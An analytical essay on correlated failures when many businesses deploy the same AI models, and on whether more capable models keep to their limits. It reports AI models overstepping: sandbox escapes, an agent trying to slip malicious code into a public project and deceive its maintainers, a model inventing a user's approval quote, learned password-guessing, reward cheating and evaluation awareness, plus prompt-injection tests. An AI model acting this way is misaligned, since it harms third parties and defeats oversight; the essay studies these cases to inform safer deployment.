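Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for tempting answers by estimating how often other models chose the same answer to each question. After this adjustment, they still found excess agreement among 38 models on ten benchmarks, but much less of it. They measured shared patterns in two models' writing by how much a compression program gained from processing their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1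 is the maximum, the excess was about 0.17 for the pairs that shared the most patterns and 0.09 for the pairs that shared the fewest. Similarity in meaning, which a buyer comparing two chatbots would notice, predicted almost nothing on its own.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much variety helps. Take N agents whose errors each have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is

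$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading decisions and measured the variance in those decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. It was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across models could not bring it below 0.010. The formula gives about 0.011 for ten such models and 0.010 for a hundred.

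Ross and colleagues found that more capable pairs of models were more alike, and that sharing a provider made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues did find a provider effect, but they had thousands of pairs. Ross and colleagues had 21, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

The same thing happens with software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models each wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than by chance. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

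So using different suppliers would give the shops some protection, but probably less than they expect, especially if they all choose the strongest models. These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, and an attacker's sentence might carry over between models more or less easily than a wrong exam answer does.

The overlap also matters when a single organization uses one model to review another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

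### When everyone uses the same ranking

Shared judgement can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them somewhat more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second relies on the same ranking as the first, including its mistakes. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would benefit from a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there are some levels of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

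Later work gives less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not look severe. Raghavan himself now thinks critics have exaggerated the problem (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

Some people may still lose out in every deployment. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of that gap is harmless, since firms that all judged perfectly would also reject the same people.

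Shops don't compete for refunds the way firms compete for candidates, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's result doesn't apply to shops. The simulation is closer to the shops' case. If the model tends to misread complaints in broken English as fraud, a customer who writes that way may get the same refusal from every shop that uses it.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

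Waymo (2026) gave the figures to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first hours went fairly smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96% of cases they later drove on by themselves. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and the broadcaster KQED both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo was counting stops, and not all of them were at dark lights.

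Queueing explains why the trouble came so suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 remote workers are on duty and each request takes one worker a minute, so together they can answer 1,800 an hour. If each of the 829 cars asks for help once an hour, fewer than half the workers are busy and hardly any car waits. If each moving car asks three times an hour, the workers can't keep up, and the queue grows until about 230 cars are standing still at any moment, each for nearly eight minutes.

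A single car that stops to ask is being cautious and does little harm. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm from hundreds of such stops. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. City records list 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the agency thinks staff left many unrecorded. An ambulance could probably have got round one stopped car on a normal evening, so adding up the risk of each car on its own would have missed most of this harm.

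Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who helped list what a car might meet on the road, called it a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software in Fortune (2025). That seems right, and it is a reason to assess the whole fleet as well as the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A test of one car could not show whether 70 operators were enough.

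Waymo can fix a shared weakness in all its cars at once. The company now marks areas with a blackout, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes its product manager as saying that cars in these areas no longer need to ask a human about traffic lights that have lost power. This removes the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from every car in the area, so a mistake in the new instructions could also make many cars fail at once.

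Something similar happened with construction zones. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Later that year the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). One company runs all those cars, and one regulator could restrict them. The 1,000 shops have no common operator, so each would have to hear about a flaw and tighten its own limits.

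### What insurers can and can't cover

An insurer that covers all 1,000 shops cares whether they fail together. If their bad days are independent, it pays about 365 claims a year at $5,000 each, or $1.8 million, and premiums of $2.1 million would cover the claims in nearly every year. If the bad days all come from a shared flaw, the average annual payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in about seven years out of ten and at least $5 million in each of the others.

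Tom's Hardware reports that Kevin Kalinich, who works on such risks at the insurance broker Aon, told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand such losses from one upstream failure. A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* compares the problem with terrorism cover. Insurers restricted that cover after the September 2001 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, until governments agreed to share the risk.

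Some insurers are moving to limit their exposure to AI claims. WR Berkley proposed an exclusion for any claim that results from any use of AI, according to The Decoder. AIG asked regulators for the option of excluding such claims but told them it had no immediate plans to use it. Other insurers cover narrower risks. Munich Re and Greenlight Re insure losses from errors by AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that correlated losses can spread even among clients with different AI providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*), which fits the evidence that models make similar errors.

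Many of these warnings come from companies that sell insurance or advice about it, and nobody has yet had to pay for an AI failure of this size. But Anthropic, which has an incentive to reassure investors, told them in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

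Envelopes should make this risk easier to insure. If all 1,000 insured shops enforce their caps, one day's refund claims can't exceed $5 million, even if all the agents fail together. Shops can't control how many others use the same model, but the insurer can refuse to cover more than 1,000 of them, much as insurers limit the number of houses they cover on one flood plain.

### Harm that no single envelope covers

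The $5 million bound holds only if every deployment has a cap. A fraudster who wants persuasive messages won't use a refund agent when another company offers the same model with almost no restrictions. For this kind of misuse, the loosest deployment matters more than the average one, and strict limits elsewhere can't compensate for it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker doesn't need to rely on a careless company. They can run the model on their own computer and choose its operating envelope, or run it without one. The developer can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them, and users can retrain a copy to stop refusing harmful requests.

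Agents can also affect one another without any link between their owners. An instruction planted in a courier's tracking page reaches every agent that reads the page. If a delay leads 1,000 agents to rebook parcels at once, they may overload the courier's system, even though each books only what its own limits allow.

Ross and colleagues simulated such a connection through a market price. Language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random, and every order moved the price they all saw. With ordinary news, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share of the trading grew. The researchers then told every model, in the same commentary, that the stated value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on a lower one. With only models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders.

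That commentary was close to an instruction, and real traders don't all read the same eight comments. But each order could have been small and well within its owner's limits, and no trader would have learned from its own account that the models were together pushing the price the wrong way.

### Is safety a property of the model?

These gaps leave open who should assess what individual deployers can't. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions. Downstream safety assesses a system in its context of use, such as a car in its operational design domain. Upstream safety assesses the model itself, for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

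*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, should sit downstream, where attackers use a model's output. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary request to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the page, which the model writing the email never sees, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

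They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, and they thought the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That was a judgement about what models could contribute in 2024, and it needs rechecking as models improve.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title, since it deals mainly with misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and planted instructions. They also accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), agrees that many measures belong in the deployment but argues that some work best in the model itself.

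The EU has written the upstream view into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Releasing the weights openly doesn't exempt them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider thresholds of this kind arbitrary.

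These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duties. Its safety chapter requires them to assess every such model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must set risk levels in advance and use them to decide whether to release the model. Developers' own frameworks are similar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model could substantially amplify existing routes to severe harm,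 and during development if it could create new ones.

A developer can do several things that 1,000 shops can't. Before release, it can measure the most the model could do with good tools and look for a flaw that would affect every customer. For an open-weight model, the period before release is the last chance to hold it back. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also see when the same strange sentence arrives at hundreds of shops. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider this kind of monitoring much easier than building safety into the model. They also want testers to look for new attacker abilities as an early warning, which in practice means testing models.

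But a developer that examines only the model can't tell whether a refund is justified, how many remote workers a fleet needs, or what will happen when its customers' agents interact with another company's agents. A computing threshold also selects models by size, although a smaller model can fail in 1,000 shops on the same day. The EU AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

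The refund flaw could still go unaddressed at both levels. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A shop that loses $5,000 would be unlikely to consider that serious and may not mention it to its supplier, so all 1,000 shops might write off the same loss without anyone adding up the total.

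## Do more capable models keep to their limits?

Suppose the shop tells the agent not to refund more than $200 at a time, but has not built this limit into the payment software. A customer is owed $230. A weak model may overlook the instruction and pay the $230. A stronger model will probably remember it. It can pass the case to staff, as the shop would want, or pay $115 twice, which does not break the rule as written.

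An enforced limit would stop the second payment. But some of the shop's limits, such as those on what the agent promises customers, exist only as instructions, and software checks can have gaps. In those cases, the outcome depends on whether the model stays inside a limit it could cross.

### Two hypotheses

More capable models might follow limits better, because they should understand better what an instruction covers, lose track of it less often in a long conversation, and work out what its writer wanted. Or they might be better at finding ways around a limit, because they try more approaches before giving up and some of those approaches lead past the limit.

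In its account of how it contains its agents, Anthropic writes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are also "better at finding unexpected paths to a goal". Many of these paths cross limits that the developers never thought to spell out.

The two effects can coexist because a model has to find a route and then use it. If r is the chance that it finds a route past the limit during a task, and t is the chance that it uses a route it has found, then the chance that it crosses the limit is

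$$c = r \times t$$

Good conduct matters more as models get better at finding ways past their limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model finds a way past its limit in 10 tasks out of 100 and takes it in half of those, so it crosses the limit 5 times. A new model finds a way in 60 tasks but takes it in only 5% of those, so it crosses 3 times. If a flaw in its training made the new model take it half the time, it would cross 30 times, six times as often as the old one.

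### A sandbox with a hole in it

Testers can measure t by leaving a route open on purpose. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

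Pogorelec reports how often individual models used credentials or files from outside their sandbox, which was again deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

On Anthropic's test of 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Pogorelec also quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws there. So although Mythos 5.2 is better at finding holes, it used the one available to it about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5 did, which supports the obedience hypothesis.

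The test gives little evidence about r, because the testers made the hole. The low rate might also make Mythos 5.2 look slightly better than it is, because in the figures cheema collected, it is the model that most often treats Anthropic's audits as tests.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could cut how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. Some overstepping therefore seems to happen because nobody has told the model where the boundary is, and the shop could fix that with a paragraph of instructions.

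### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, uses a broader audit. One AI model sets up a scenario and probes the model under test, and another scores the result on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Each model tested goes through about 4,100 sessions. The scenarios are deliberately awkward, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

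Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints significantly less often than earlier models did. It tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5. However, it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to proceed without a required approval, but less likely than Mythos 5. It also more readily accepted claims of authority it could not verify than Opus 5 did.

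Anthropic reads this pattern as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish its task, not that it wants more control over its surroundings. The model rarely probes for permissions unprompted, which fits that reading.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to reach some version of the user's goal. In one case, the software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. So if the shop requires staff to approve refunds above $200, the approval should come from a staff member's own login, not from a text field that the agent fills in.

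OpenAI presented both GPT-5.6 and its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as more capable than their predecessors, but only Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

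### Staying on the subject

In these tests, agents have computers to explore, but the shop's agent mostly needs to stick to refunds. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of limit by using written instructions to turn each model into 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank's helper, a human-resources helper and a medical appointment scheduler. The instructions listed what the agent should and shouldn't answer, gave it a standard reply for other subjects, and told it to resist attempts to change its role.

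Each agent then received three sorts of question:

- 50 questions that belonged to its job.
- 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.
- The same exam questions, reworded by another model to look as if they belonged to the job.

With versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, this came to more than 220,000 questions per model. The score combines A, the percentage of proper questions that the agent accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

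$$S = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

An agent scores zero if it either answers everything or refuses everything. The English scores below compare a smaller and a larger model from each family. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 billion | 24 | 70 billion | 54 |
| Gemma | 12 billion | 40 | 27 billion | 64 |
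| Phi | 4 billion | 49 | 15 billion | 70 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 63 | 120 billion | 73 |
| Qwen | 30 billion | 65 | 235 billion | 78 |
| Mistral | 8 billion | 50 | 24 billion | 80 |
| GPT | GPT-4o mini | 77 | GPT-5 | 89 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku | 60 | Opus 4.1 | 97 |

The larger model does better in every row, which fits the obedience hypothesis. Lei and colleagues also tested Qwen at more sizes, and those scores didn't rise steadily with size. They were 31 at 0.6 billion parameters, 17 at 1.7 billion, 51 at 4 billion and 79 at 8 billion. The 14-billion and 32-billion models both scored 72, and the 235-billion model scored 78. Following this kind of instruction seems to take a certain amount of ability, beyond which more ability doesn't help much by itself.

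Most failures were on disguised off-topic questions. The largest Qwen model refused 99% of the plain off-topic questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions and 63% of the disguised ones, and Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of the disguised questions but only 8% of the plain ones.

Answering one disguised question also made the models more likely to answer others. In the human-resources agent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% after a first answer, and the Mistral model's from 93% to 29%. A shop that tests only single messages would miss this, even though a customer who gets one off-topic answer can keep asking in the same conversation.

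Letting a model reason at length before it answers usually makes it more capable, but here it lowered the average score across seven sizes of Qwen from 55 to 44. Two of the seven improved a lot and the other five declined. Lei and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a justification for accepting a disguised question, which would be a small-scale example of the search hypothesis.

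The flagship models in this test date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores of 89 to 97 are probably out of date. Lei and colleagues warned that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. They got ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the agent's job by disguising it further. The off-topic questions were also harmless. A bank's assistant does the bank very little harm by answering a history question, and a model that answers one may still refuse to reveal an account balance.

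### 122 runs at the UK's institute

In July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet without being asked to. AISI counted 19 such actions. The table also gives Anthropic's figure for the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

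| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people who maintain it. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it considers several cases close calls because people's vigilance stopped the agent and no technical barrier would have.

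The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. The public doesn't get the models in that state. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to target real people, because it didn't think models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed.

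The agents crossed a limit that any human tester would have taken for granted, but that was neither written down nor enforced. The internet connection was open, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. OffTopicEval can't detect this kind of failure, because it tests only whether a model follows the rules in its prompt. The shop's agent would make a much milder version of the same mistake if it paid $115 twice.

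AISI isn't sure when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Mistaking the maintainers for characters in an exercise is different from deciding to deceive real people, though the difference would not have mattered to the maintainers.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. But they weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and reused, which could make later runs more likely to go wrong. The other five models had no incidents, but 44 runs without one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

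In the September system card, Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, saying that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### How often, and out of what?

The rate of nine runs in 43 is for Mythos 5 in one difficult exercise with an open internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of how much the rate depends on the setting. It describes four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

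Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of test, and found no other case as severe as these four, a rate of about one in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no route to an outside system. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Three of the four cases were found there, a rate of one in 47,000.

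None of these rates applies to the refund agent, which has no internet connection and no hacking tasks. They suggest that a figure for how often a model oversteps means little without knowing what opportunities it had to do so. They also don't show that overstepping simply rises with capability, since one of the four cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6 from January 2026, well before Mythos 5.

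### Capability or training?

To decide between the two hypotheses, researchers would need to make a model more capable without changing any part of its training that shapes conduct. Developers don't release models that way. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to changes ranging from its pretraining data to how OpenAI graded its later training. Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the flags could have halved because of the training changes, the added capability, or both. OpenAI adds that the models' awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations show.

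Comparing models of the same generation removes some of the difference in training, but it doesn't give a consistent answer. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in hacking skill but used the hole in the sandbox at similar rates, 3.3% and 3.1%. In the audit for the September system card, Opus 5 did better on measures of overstepping than both Mythos 5, which is more capable at hacking, and Sonnet 5, a smaller model. If conduct simply improved or worsened with capability, Opus 5 should have scored between the other two.

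Training can accidentally teach a model to overstep its limits. The system card describes training tasks in which a model had to operate a computer and reached a login screen without having the password. Guessing a common password sometimes worked, and the model was then rewarded for finishing the task. When Anthropic later gave its models new tasks with login screens, every model tried to obtain credentials every time. Mythos 5.1 went further than guessing in about 20% of attempts.

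Anthropic's explanation connects the two hypotheses. Its staff had checked many of the training tasks with older models, which could not find some of the loopholes. A stronger model found them during training and was rewarded for using them. A model that is better at finding loopholes can therefore behave worse if nobody closes them first. After a review, Anthropic judged that about half of its computer-use tasks either rewarded such behaviour or left room for it, and it withdrew those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

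More capable models can also keep to their limits better. In a large set of coding tasks, earlier Claude models earned rewards by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of training episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. On a comparable set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 still attempted to cheat in roughly a fifth of episodes, though less often than the other models.

Comparing two models on the same test can mislead if they handle different requests. A safeguard on Fable 5.1 hands requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one stress test, an attacker planted instructions in material that a coding agent read, and succeeded in 57% of attempts. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard probably sent Opus 4.8 the requests that most resembled an attack, so these results don't show that the newer model resists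 attacks better.

The Qwen models come closest to a controlled comparison, since one company built them all at different sizes, and their scores level off from 8 billion parameters. Another result from Lei and colleagues suggests that factors other than capability affect the scores. They added a sentence after each user's message telling the model to forget that text and focus on its original instructions. This raised the 70-billion Llama model's score from 54 to 95, a larger gain than moving up from the 8-billion model gave. The same sentence lowered the 27-billion Gemma model's score from 64 to 51, because the model began refusing most of the questions it should have answered.

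The shop can't run the controlled experiment either, but it can measure how a model behaves at the shop's own limits without knowing why. It could collect 300 old complaints in which the customer was owed more than $200, keep the limit in the instructions, connect the agent to a payment tool that moves no money, and count how often it splits a refund. If it never does, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1%. The shop would need to repeat the test for each new model.

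## Does the same envelope restrain a more capable model less?

The shop may replace the model behind its refund agent every few months without changing the agent's three tools or refund limits. In several tests, newer models crossed their limits less often than older ones. But the shop also needs to know what a model could do with those tools if it misbehaved or if a dishonest customer took control of it, which depends on the model's reach.

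### The argument with permissions held fixed

Call a behaviour a complete rule for what a model outputs next, given everything it has seen so far. Let B(M) be the set of behaviours that model M can carry out, and let o(b, P) be the outcome when behaviour b runs with permissions P. The model's reach is then

$$R(M, P) = \{\, o(b, P) : b \in B(M) \,\}$$

Suppose a strong model S can do everything that a weak model W can, and more. Then

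$$B(W) \subseteq B(S) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(W, P) \subseteq R(S, P)$$

If W can bring about an outcome, one of its behaviours produces it. S can carry out the same behaviour with the same permissions, so S has at least W's reach.

A more capable model may be able to do no more than a weaker one within the same envelope. Every set of permissions limits the outcomes that any behaviour could produce with them, however clever. A more capable model can reach more of those outcomes, but none beyond them. Any model that can write "200" in a form field can already pay out as much as the shop's payment software allows, so a more capable model can't pay out more.

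The premise that S can do everything W can is only roughly true of real models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A successor with a better average could still fail at something GPT-5 always got right. This probably makes little difference to the shop's worst case, since a model that is better overall has most likely gained more harmful options than it has lost.

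### Limits on effects and limits on channels

An effect limit caps an outcome, such as the money that leaves the shop's account. A channel limit restricts the means an agent can use, such as a command line, one website or a number of tokens, but doesn't cap what the agent achieves with them. To tell them apart, the shop can imagine the best fraudster or programmer in the world in the agent's place. If the worst case stays the same, the limit is an effect limit.

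| Permission | What the limit fixes | What can grow with skill |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 per conversation and $5,000 a day | The most the shop can lose through refunds | Nothing, in money terms |
| Reading one customer's orders | The records the model sees | What it can infer from them |
| A command line in one folder | Where its programs can write | What those programs do |
| One approved website | The address | How many of the site's functions it finds a use for |
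| A budget of a million tokens | The amount of text it processes | The work it gets done |
| A reply box | Who reads the text | What the reader does next |

Effect limits hold at any level of capability if the software enforces them correctly, but channel limits allow more as a model's skill grows. When Anthropic approved an address for its office agent, it found that a website can offer more than its name suggests, and a better model will probably find more of it. Anthropic also reports that Claude has searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Permission to read a repository often includes its history, so a weaker model would fail to look there only because it didn't think of it.

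Some limits hold in one respect and loosen in another as models improve. A $1,000 cap on model use still limits the bill, but the amount of work that $1,000 buys keeps rising. Time limits work the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, researchers randomly gave people one of two Claude models and eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which left them about 3.6 hours to improve on it.

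### One repository, eleven days

Companies commonly give a programming agent permission to edit one code repository. A manager who did so two years ago probably expected it to fix bugs.

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines and the job took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could have fixed nothing else, and writes that "we never would've done that". Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but the code is public and the new version runs in Anthropic's own products.

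The translation had always been possible for someone with permission to edit the repository, but more capable models could do more with that permission.

Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude, watched the work for most of the 11 days, and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. The copies could test whether each piece worked by running Bun's suite of more than a million checks, and few companies have a test suite that thorough.

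His account also shows that capping some resources can leave others uncapped. Asking the copies not to overload the computer wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system cap their memory and processor use. The machine then ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Human review didn't keep up with the model's output. The port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them carefully would take around 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on the tests and on other copies of Claude, which looked for errors in each change. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. A rule that a person must approve every change restrains an agent that writes a hundred thousand lines a day much less than one that writes a hundred, because people read no faster.

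An effect limit, such as software that rejects more than 1,000 changed lines a day, would have stopped any model from replacing Bun's code in a fortnight, but it would also have stretched the port to almost three years. That limit would suit an agent whose job is fixing bugs, but it would have made this project impractical.

### The length of task that agents complete

METR's measurements of task length come close to an experiment in which the permissions stay the same and the model changes. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Task length here is the time people need, and agents usually finish several times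 faster. The experiment is imperfect because METR chooses and adjusts the harness for each model.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured time horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. That estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

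In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a company that reviews its agents' permissions once a year would find each time that the same command line allows tasks ten times as long.

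Statisticians have questioned what these hours mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that models find two-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent progress has been in the harder range. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and it matters more to a company deciding how often to review its permissions.

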